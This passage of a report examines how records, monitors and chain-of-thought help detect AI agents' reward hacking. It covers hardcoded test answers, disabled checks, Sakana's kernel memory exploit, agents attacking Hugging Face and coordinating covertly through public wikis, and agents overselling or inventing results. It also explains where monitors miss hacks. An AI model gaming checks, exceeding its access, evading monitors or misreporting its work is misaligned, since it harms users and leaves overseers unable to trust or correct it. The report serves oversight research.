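The written reasoning may have made little difference to whether the researchers eventually noticed these two hacks. They spotted `exit(0)` at the same time as the monitor. The monitor found `raise SkipTest` first, but they thought they would have found it soon afterward because it was so common. Written reasoning was probably more useful for rare hacks that worked on only one problem. In one such case, the agent decompiled leftover files to get readable code for the reference solution. Baker and colleagues couldn't measure the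 monitor's recall on these hacks because they had no independent way to count them, but they said they had come across few hacks that it hadn't flagged.

Reasoning can also help establish intent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an August 2026 paper, notes that a record of actions alone may reveal an invalid step without showing whether the agent knew it was exploiting a weakness. In one transcript that CAISI reviewed, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail. It disabled the check instead and passed. That might be a deliberate cheat or a very poor repair, and the edit looks the same in both cases.

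### Hacks that the agent doesn't explain

An agent may not explain a hack in its written reasoning. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes among models that reveal their reasoning. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would miss the other 28%.

Thaman could count the silent cases because the benchmark identifies hacks by applying fixed rules to the commands, the files read and written, and any changes to protected files, rather than by using the agent's reasoning. In one task, for example, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identification numbers, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. An o3 run listed the folder's contents, noticed a file that belonged to the grading program, and copied the numbers from it in two steps. The rules flag any attempt to read that file, whatever the agent writes about it.

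To check the rules, Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. This is good evidence that most flags are right, but weaker evidence that the rules catch nearly every hack. Finding no hacks in 50 unflagged runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% among such runs, and the average rate the rules detected under normal conditions was 6.5%. The rules could therefore be missing almost as many hacks as they find.

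A model's stated rationale doesn't always admit to cheating. One DeepSeek model had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It invented the figures and submitted an empty file in place of the model, explaining that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. A monitor looking for words like "cheat" would not flag that explanation. It would have to compare the explanation with the empty file to detect the problem.

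Later evidence suggests that newer models often don't disclose their cheating. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported on cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and didn't reliably admit to it when asked. The result may not carry over directly to ordinary coding tasks. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the reported results.

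Reasoning can also become too short to help detect hacking. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained with flawed rewards until they hacked on at least 59% of coding problems. A monitor could recognize the hacks when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, but not when it had shrunk to a few uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor helped only a little. Even when the monitor succeeded, the useful part of the reasoning was a draft of the code, which a reviewer could also have found in the finished file.

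### How much rested on files and how much on reasoning

The finished files were enough to reveal some hacks, such as hardcoded answers and o3's altered equality operator, although a reviewer still had to recognize them. The files did not reveal the copied fixes, which people confirmed from recorded commands. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also relied mainly on recorded commands, file access, and changes to protected files. Neither method required an explanation from the agent.

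OpenAI's comparison is the only one here that measures how much written reasoning adds. Recall was 60% when the monitor had only the actions and 95% when it also had the reasoning, so the actions alone were enough to catch nearly two-thirds as many hacks. METR's results don't allow a similar calculation, because its reviewers read explanations and code together and didn't report which they relied on in each case.

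These figures could understate how much an agent's written reasoning helps detect hacks. OpenAI's text search and Thaman's rules both identified hacks by what the agent did, so they could not count hacks visible only in its reasoning. In the o3 run where the model planned to answer physics questions wrongly, for example, the wrong answers would have looked like ordinary mistakes without the chain of thought.

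## Durability and repeated review

Suppose an engineer watches the agent's screen while it works on `parse_date`. The agent types three complete dates into the function, and she doesn't notice anything wrong. If nobody saved the run, that was her only chance to catch the problem. With a saved transcript, she can look again the next day or pass it to the colleague who wrote the tests. A year later, the company can run a better monitor over it or check for behavior that nobody thought suspicious at the time. For example, once people knew that agents copied fixes from later commits, anyone with old transcripts could search them for `git show`.

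On the other hand, the engineer who watches live can stop the agent, which no later reader can do.

### Four steps to catching a hack

Four things have to happen before a reviewer catches a hack from a record. The system has to record the hack (with probability m), and the record has to survive until somebody wants it (s). Somebody then has to read it (a) and recognize the hack (d). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of catching the hack in one review is their product:

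`m × s × a × d`

Suppose, for example, that the company's system records 90% of hacks and 95% of those records survive. A reviewer reads one record in five and recognizes 60% of the hacks in what he reads. His chance of catching a given hack is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.10. An engineer watching live with the same attention and skill would have a chance of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because she doesn't depend on a record. For a single review, then, the only advantage of a record is that the reviewer can choose when to read it.

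The benefit comes from later looks. If the record survives, each reviewer has a 0.12 chance of catching the hack and a 0.88 chance of missing it. When n reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.88 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them catches it is:

`m × s × [1 − (1 − a × d)^n]`

m and s stay outside the brackets because every reviewer depends on the same record. If the record was never made, or somebody deleted it, it is missing for all of them.

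| Number of reviews | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.855 | 0.513 |

The right-hand column assumes that all the reviewers miss the same 40% of hacks, perhaps because they all use the same monitor. More reviews then raise only the chance that somebody reads the record, and the formula becomes `m × s × d × [1 − (1 − a)^n]`. Even in the better column, the chance of detection cannot exceed m × s, which is 0.855 here, however many reviews take place.

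METR's score check and its monitor each found hacks that the other missed, so real methods don't always miss the same hacks. But reviewers can still all choose to read the same records. If all ten open only the runs with the highest scores, and these are always the same fifth of the records, they catch 0.17 of the hacks, much less than either column suggests. A monitor that reads every record catches 0.51 in a single pass, even if it recognizes only 60% of hacks.

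METR later went back to old runs of o3. It had seen descriptions of reward hacks in the model's output and wanted to know whether the chain of thought, which OpenAI held, contained the same reasoning. METR wrote a monitor to estimate the likelihood of reward hacking from the task, chain of thought and answer. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 queries METR had already made, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random ones from the rest.

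The chain of thought in the flagged cases did contain reasoning about reward hacking, but it closely resembled what o3 had written in its output, so it mostly confirmed the hacks and added little new information. The exercise is much weaker evidence about hacks that the monitor missed, because even if all ten random cases were clean, as many as a quarter of the remaining queries could have contained hacks.

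### The Sakana kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and repeatedly revise kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The company claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. With their report, Lange and his co-authors released a dataset of all the kernels the system had discovered, which they described as "verified".

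A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation, as Clark reported in *Import AI 401* (2025). Sakana confirmed the flaw in a correction, reprinted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, saying that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and could sometimes avoid the correctness check. Sakana also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks, made its evaluation harder to cheat and apologized.

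The benchmark was KernelBench, and *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a hack of this general kind. The evaluator computes the right answer with the original program, then releases the memory that holds it. The kernel under test gets the same memory for its output and does nothing, so the evaluator reads the old answer and passes the kernel. Someone who reads the kernel's code can see that it computes nothing, but rerunning the evaluator would only produce more passes. Publishing the kernels brought in readers who didn't depend on the evaluator.

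That September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported Sakana's tests of a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with known loopholes reduced the average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Some cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. These figures show how much the loopholes can inflate a result, but they don't measure the error in the February claims because this version used newer models.

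Other researchers went back to the original archive a year after its release. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a new system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, a language model checked the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct for signs of cheating. If it rejected that kernel, it moved on to the next fastest. It read 450 kernels, accepted one for each of 52 problems, and rejected the other 398. The accepted kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch.

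The rejected share is a poor estimate for the whole archive of roughly 30,000 kernels, because the search started with the fastest ones, where cheating is most likely. Some of the rejected kernels only called PyTorch's existing routines. This isn't cheating in the usual sense, since the results are correct, but it defeats the purpose of a test of kernel writing. The researchers didn't run the kernels themselves, and a strict filter made their own system look better by comparison. Still, they could do this work without Sakana's help because the files were public.

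The same researchers reviewed their own agents' saved attempts with a check that doesn't depend on knowing any particular hack. They estimated the shortest time in which the hardware could do the work and flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than that. This check alone found few cases, since most of the cheats weren't impossibly fast, but a language model that read the code alongside the estimate found many more. In one setup using GPT-5.2, the average speedup would have been 5.34 times without filtering and was 2.85 times with it. A drawback of reviewing afterward was that the agents couldn't correct small faults that a live check would have revealed.

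### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness. Hundreds of the agents instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI had different kinds of records of the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used language models to turn a log of the attackers' actions, with more than 17,000 recorded events, into a timeline within hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines. The company's later technical account, which Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions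 over four and a half days. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on a sandbox, a separate computing environment that the attackers had used. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face could work out from these records how the attackers got in, when they acted and which credentials they had accessed, but not which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

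The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records of the agents' messages and reasoning, working at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. The researchers had access to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought.

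The two sets of records led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the attackers' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no honest solution to steal. A search through a company's datasets looks much the same in an action log whether the intruder wants answers or information about the scorer.

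The investigators also needed more than one visit. They had planned a single two-day visit, for which OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can't show what share of the agents took part. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts selected only because they mentioned the message board. The final report estimates that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. On the last visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

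To estimate how much the transcripts missed, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why many of the agents stopped at once early on 12 July, and they couldn't rule out changes to the records before OpenAI copied them. They also couldn't question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

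Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

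Two reviews by the same model are closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the middle one. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no specific case of this.

### Using a saved hack for repairs

A company that keeps the hardcoded date parser can use it to improve its tests. Suppose it adds a fourth date, `05/06/2025`, and runs the saved parser again. The parser fails, so the new test closes that loophole. The company can rerun the parser whenever somebody edits the tests, to check that the loophole hasn't reopened. Programmers call this a regression test, although the term usually refers to checking a program for old bugs.

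METR recommends this kind of repair over punishing the model. When a monitor finds a hack, developers can fix the scoring program so that the hack no longer works, which gives the model no reason to hide it. To do that, they need to know exactly how the hack worked, so a note that "the agent cheated" isn't enough.

Developers of kernel-writing systems have used their collections of hacks in this way. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model cheated during training, for instance by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and the strict rules its developers added to prevent this. The Stanford lab revised KernelBench's tasks and tests after listing the hacks it had seen. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that runs each kernel with varied inputs and starting conditions, so that a kernel written for one case should fail. Such repairs work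 best against known hacks. When Poolside closed one source of copied fixes, for example, its agents looked for another.

Saved hacks can also be used to test the monitors. METR had been using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, but had no reliable set of examples to test them on. It built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on software and research tasks. METR found the reward hacks by searching existing runs for strange scores and for words such as "cheating" and "fast path", and by using models to search for others. People then reviewed every candidate and confirmed 103 hacks that the models had committed without being prompted to. They also confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless, to test for false alarms.

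The best monitor, GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacks when METR set it to flag 5% of the harmless runs. METR thought it could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. If ten independent monitors each reviewed every run at that setting, about 40% of the harmless runs would get at least one flag.

The dataset also includes individual failures that an average would hide. In one run, an agent that had to write a fast kernel changed the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Because the transcript was saved, METR can test whether each new monitor makes the same mistake on the same run.

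Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to how well monitors caught reward hacking in MALT. In OpenAI's comparison, the monitor that couldn't see the reasoning missed far more hacks than the one that could. METR suspects that the reasoning mattered less in MALT because an attempted hack shows up in the code anyway. But OpenAI's hacks were in the code too, so part of the explanation may be that METR's monitors were stronger. METR also had only a few hacking runs with visible reasoning to compare.

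The 87% may be too high for hacks in general. METR could include only hacks it had already found through odd scores, telltale words and other models. A hack with an ordinary score and no telltale words was less likely to get into the collection, and is probably also harder for a monitor to catch. Some may still be in the 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed harmless without checking each one. METR estimates that 6% of these, or about 490, have the wrong label, though not all of them would be reward hacks.

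## Attribution to a model and a run

Suppose the company with the date parser finds three hardcoded dates in its code six months after they were added. The commit lists an engineer, Priya Shah, as the author. She remembers using a coding agent that week, but not which one or what she asked it to do.

Attribution means tying a recorded act to the model, run and instruction that produced it. So far the company has only an *account*, Priya's, which is enough to ask her about the code or limit what she can change. If it knew the *model and version*, it could report the problem to the right developer, who would then know which model to retrain. The version matters because one developer's models can behave quite differently, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors did on EvilGenie. The *run* is the session, including its tools, permissions and time limit. The *instruction* is what Priya asked for,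 and it can settle whether the agent cheated, because the agent did nothing wrong if she wanted a throwaway demonstration with three dates.

Knowing which model an agent ran often isn't enough to explain why it cheated. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on the same 71 mathematics problems. All of them ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and were told not to cheat. After the group had correctly solved 37 problems, an agent called prover-theta found a way to fool the automatic grader. Accepted solutions went into a library that every agent could read, so the trick spread, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 accepted.

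DeepMind's researchers were able to classify each of the 100 agents, and found that 9% used the exploit, 5% hesitated before using it, 24% refused and objected, and 62% never learned of it. All the agents ran on the same model, so only the records of individual runs could help explain why they behaved differently. Some agents had seen false proofs pass and concluded that the ban on cheating was a bluff, which gives a developer a reason to fix the grader as well as the model.

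The instruction can matter just as much. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge. Someone who found the file could hardly have guessed why it was there, but OpenAI could explain it because it knew the user had asked for the names of lakes above a certain size, with a browser citation. The model had found the answer by running a Python program and had no web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to create one. A developer who knows this can change how the model handles requests for citations.

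Some repairs don't need attribution. Priya's company can delete the hardcoded dates and add a fourth test without knowing where the dates came from. But to retrain the model that cheated, a developer has to know that the model was its own. The developer also has to recreate the conditions in which the model cheated to tell whether the retraining worked.

### What a commit records about its author

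If Priya had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and left its settings alone, the commit might have looked like this:

```
Author: Priya Shah <priya@example.com>
Date:   Tue Mar 3 16:52:10 2026

    Fix day/month order

    Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

Git takes the author's name and email address from a settings file, where anyone can type any name. The last line of the commit message, called a trailer, is ordinary text. Claude Code adds it automatically, but the user can switch it off or delete it. Programmers can also sign a commit with a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, but not who or what wrote the code. Even when accurate, this trailer gives only the name "Claude", without a version, a run or an instruction.

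The commit becomes harder to interpret if Priya edits the agent's work before committing it. Suppose the agent swapped the day and month correctly but broke something else, and Priya hardcoded the three dates to make the tests pass. Git stores the result as one commit, and a reviewer who saw the trailer would probably blame Claude for the hardcoding. If the agent had hardcoded the dates and Priya had deleted the trailer, he would blame her. To separate their work, he would need a copy of the file from the moment the agent finished.

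### Finding agents' work on GitHub

Researchers who study coding agents on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, have the same problem on a much larger scale. Most of them use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests (proposals to merge a set of commits into a project). The first version, introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests by coding agents. By February 2026, the version in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) had 932,791, from five agents and 116,211 projects.

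According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, by labels that the agents' platforms add, and by information in the commits. These methods work only if the agent or its user discloses the agent's involvement. *AgenTag* (2026) notes that Claude Code works under the developer's account, so AIDev can find its pull requests only by the trailer. In the part of the dataset that *AgenTag* analyzes, OpenAI's Codex accounts for 21,793 of 33,580 pull requests and Claude Code for only 458. Claude Code's count depends on how many people kept the trailer as well as on how many used the tool.

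Missing trailers also affect comparisons with human programmers. The 2025 paper compared agents' work with 6,628 pull requests that it classed as human because none of the known agents had opened them. Priya's commit without its trailer would fall into the human group. If many pull requests were like hers, the comparison would make agents and people look more alike than they are.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) tries to identify agents when labels are missing by training statistical models on habits that distinguish one agent's pull requests from another's. It concludes that these habits allow reliable attribution, even when a person submits the agent's work. *AgenTag* attempts the same but first removes the trailers, since a program could otherwise identify Claude Code just by reading its name.

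Both studies relied on pull requests whose agent was already known. Nobody has verified labels for the undisclosed ones, and a developer who hides an agent's involvement may also rewrite its code and messages. High overall accuracy could also be misleading, because a program that always answered "Codex" would be right about 65% of the time on this dataset. Even a correct answer identifies only the product, and products such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot let users choose between models from several companies.

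Some newer tools save the session along with the code. Entire, a startup founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, stores the agent's transcript in the project's repository when the engineer commits. Agent Trace, a draft format that Cursor published in January 2026, links ranges of lines to a model and a conversation, with separate labels for human, AI and mixed work. With either, Priya's company could have traced the three dates to the request she typed. But someone has to install the tool before the agent starts work. Transcripts can also contain passwords and private data, which gives companies a reason to delete them. The information also comes from software on the engineer's machine, so she could alter it.

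### The wiki case

Agents also cheat on tasks that involve no programming. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen launched a site called collusion.wiki with about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written while looking up facts on the web. Most of the posts had originally appeared on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE lists Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org among the other sites.

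The researchers worked out the task from the posts. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, on subjects such as tobacco use in the US in 1990. It had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break (43 and a half minutes in one case) in which it could prepare without knowing what came next. It might have only about a minute for each later question. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned what was coming could find the answer during its break. The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They discovered that the wiki's old software let them post anyway, and they used it to share answers, sources and ways around their restrictions.

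The first posts on DSE wiki date from 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and began deleting it. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* says that the moderator was then deleting about 100 pages a day, while the agents created about 400. On 19 June one agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

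The deletions destroyed very little because the wiki keeps its edit history, from which the researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages. They couldn't recover a few because the sites don't save very short edits. DSE wiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site, Fractal, keeps only those of more than 100. The researchers' published copy leaves out personal information and almost all human edits, so anyone checking how they told agents from people has to use the original sites.

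The agents were looking up statistics, but their wiki edits left a version history much like Git's, so durable, attributable records are not unique to programming. The wiki's records were better for attribution than Git's in one respect, because its server logged the network address behind each edit as well as the name the agent had chosen.

The history also lasted long enough for outsiders to find it. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the researchers began looking for traces of agents after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, which kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to, and its suggestions included the software behind DSE wiki. By then it was August, and the agents had not posted for weeks. The researchers needed the history to work out who was behind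 the posts, which the moderator had noticed in June without it.

### What the wiki's records proved

The researchers combined several kinds of evidence, none of which named the operator by itself:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26" | The posters chose these names | They were OpenAI's models |
| Microsoft Azure addresses for 98.5% of about 17,000 edits | The edits came through Microsoft's cloud service | OpenAI was running the agents there |
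| Requests for the same pages, usually within minutes, from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool | Somebody was using OpenAI's tool to read the new posts | The agents that wrote the posts were also reading them |
| Visits from 21 June by 13 addresses registered to OpenAI | Somebody on OpenAI's network opened the pages | Employees found the agents and stopped them |

The names are the weakest evidence, since anyone can call themselves "OpenAIResearcher", just as anyone can type a name into Git's settings. Only about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The Azure addresses aren't conclusive either, because many other companies rent computers from Microsoft. The page requests are much stronger evidence. OpenAI publishes the addresses of its fetching tool, and in June alone the researchers counted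 380,901 requests from those addresses to sites that few people had reason to visit.

These requests pointed to OpenAI's models, but a customer could have been running the models. The researchers thought this unlikely. The activity lasted six weeks under more than 3,700 names, which would have been expensive for an outsider. The researchers couldn't find the task in any public benchmark, and the agents tried attacks on the wiki that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent.

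OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own. It had first told Reuters that it hadn't yet reviewed the report and that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. In its statement of 5 September, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that in the "wiki incident" "our agents wrote to several internet sites", and that it had considered the incident similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed.

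As Nolan points out, the statement didn't say when OpenAI had found out, so it didn't confirm that employees had shut the agents down in June. The timing is suggestive, because the first visits came on 21 June and the main activity ended a day later. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the visits as evidence that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face in July. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks. But a batch of tasks could have ended on 22 June for some other reason, and the July posts show that any shutdown was incomplete or that another batch started later.

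Even with OpenAI's confirmation, the public evidence identifies the company but not the model version or the individual runs. The researchers don't know whether the agents were in training or being tested. They had only the agents' posts, not their chains of thought, whereas the investigators who worked at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack could quote individual agents' reasoning in METR (2026). Accounts of the task also differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability, while the researchers described a web-lookup task.

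These gaps affect what a developer should repair. Willison asks how so many agents chose the same obscure wiki, and suggests that training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it until the model learned to go there. If so, OpenAI would need to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. If each agent found the wiki by searching, tightening the network restrictions might be enough. The posts alone can't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI could test the first by asking the model about the wiki with its web access switched off.

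Agent activity on other sites has been harder to attribute. Fortune (2026) reports that some agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. These requests wrote a user's access key and the agents' queries for FBI crime data into a publicly readable log. By 10 September volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a high-school chemistry class's wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that for most of the new finds, the volunteers could read the posts but could not tell which company was running the agents.

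Site owners have better records than volunteers do, but they still struggle with attribution. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems for similar activity. The foundation found test edits, a few possibly malicious changes to a citation tool, and millions of automated requests. It attributes these to agents that it "believe[s]" OpenAI operated, and stresses how much work the attribution took. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and get the community's approval, but nobody had requested approval for these agents.

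## Advice, summaries and speech

The fourth premise is that advice, summaries and speech leave no record comparable to a code change. Suppose that Priya's company starts selling to Americans, who type the month first. She wants the date parser to guess the order by treating dates that can only be American, such as `12/25/2025`, as American and all others as British. This is a bad plan, because an American who types `03/04/2025` for 4 March would get 3 April. She asks an AI assistant about the plan, and it calls the plan sensible.

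The assistant may have made an honest mistake. But developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, and people tend to like agreement, so an assistant can score well by pleasing users instead of being right. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Pleasing users in this way fits the definition of reward hacking as well as the hardcoded dates do. Whether anyone could detect it later depends on what evidence is missing.

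If Priya asked her question aloud and nothing recorded the answer, the output itself is missing. If she tells a colleague that the assistant approved her plan, he can't find out whether it flattered her, misheard the question, or gave a warning about American dates that she has forgotten.

A company may keep a summary for years after its source is deleted, with nothing to check it against. Suppose an assistant listens to a customer call, writes a summary and deletes the recording. The customer's answer about date formats was inaudible, and an honest assistant would note this in the summary. An assistant trained on readers' approval might instead write that the customer was happy with either format, because readers prefer a summary without gaps.

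Sometimes nobody connects saved advice with its effect. Suppose Priya asks her question, gives the answer a thumbs-up and closes the chat, which the service saves. The developer gets her rating that day. Three months later customers complain about the wrong dates, but nobody sends their complaints to the developer. If the rating is the only measure, pleasing advice scores as well as good advice. A coding agent's tests at least run on the finished function, although they also miss problems that customers have later.

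A reviewer may also lack permission to read evidence that exists. When an assistant agrees with one user, that user may be right. If it agrees with nearly everybody about their business plans, illnesses and marriages, it is probably sacrificing accuracy to win approval. But a researcher could discover this pattern only by reading conversations that thousands of people expected to stay private.

Code can have the same gaps. An agent that replaces a function in memory may leave no trace, and outsiders can't read a company's private repository. The gaps also need different remedies. Recording every spoken conversation would preserve the assistant's answers, but it wouldn't show what happened after Priya followed the advice or give a researcher the right to listen.

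### Coding agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually summarizes what it did for the user in ordinary language. The transcript often still contains a record of the work being summarized. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, compares these summaries with that record.

Transluce, a research lab, studied about 8,600 sessions of real work, with no planted opportunities to cheat. More than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of coding sessions collected automatically from open-source developers' repositories, and the rest were Transluce's own. Transluce used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to look for "overselling" and "monitor evasion" in the sessions. Overselling means leading the user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Monitor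 evasion means that an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission.

To find overselling, the judge lists the agent's claims about what it did, what works and what it checked. It then looks for the evidence the agent had, including command results and the agent's written reasoning. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it or if the agent claims to have verified something it never did.

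For example, an agent might report "Date parser fixed, all tests pass". This is overselling if the last test run printed `2 passed, 1 failed`, or if the agent never ran the tests, even if they would have passed. An agent that adds "I haven't run the tests" is not overselling, but a general invitation to report any problems isn't enough. A later correction doesn't cancel the original claim either.

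The judge marks a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, or if the behavior was flagrant. In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a project and record the user's decisions for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice each time and saved it as the user's decision. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

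| Sessions | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

About a third of the public sessions contained overselling, although one exaggerated claim was enough for a session to count. The much lower rate in Transluce's own sessions could reflect different tasks, users or models. Transluce warns against comparing models on these data because people used the models for different work. Individual users can also affect the results, as one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written detailed review rules that the agents could break.

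The figures depend on how well the judge applied the rubric. Transluce refined the rubric's wording by checking severe cases among 100 random sessions and comparing the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. These checks mainly remove false alarms from the severe cases. They provide less assurance about the far more numerous milder cases, or about severe cases that the judge missed. Transluce gives no error rate for the finished judge.

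Even with the transcript, some reports were hard to check. Agents often claimed that a failing test was unrelated to their changes, but they seldom confirmed that the test had failed before they started. Most of these cases remained ambiguous. Transluce also found it harder to catch misleading omissions than false statements, because the judge had to search the entire session for something the agent should have done or mentioned. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes a clearer case from OpenAI's October 2026 report, in which an agent denied making a change that was in its own work.

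The user with the invented interview knew that nobody had asked him any questions, so he could suspect a problem without a transcript. Without one, though, he would have had trouble finding out whether the agent had ignored his answers, lost them or made them up.

### Medical notes without the recording

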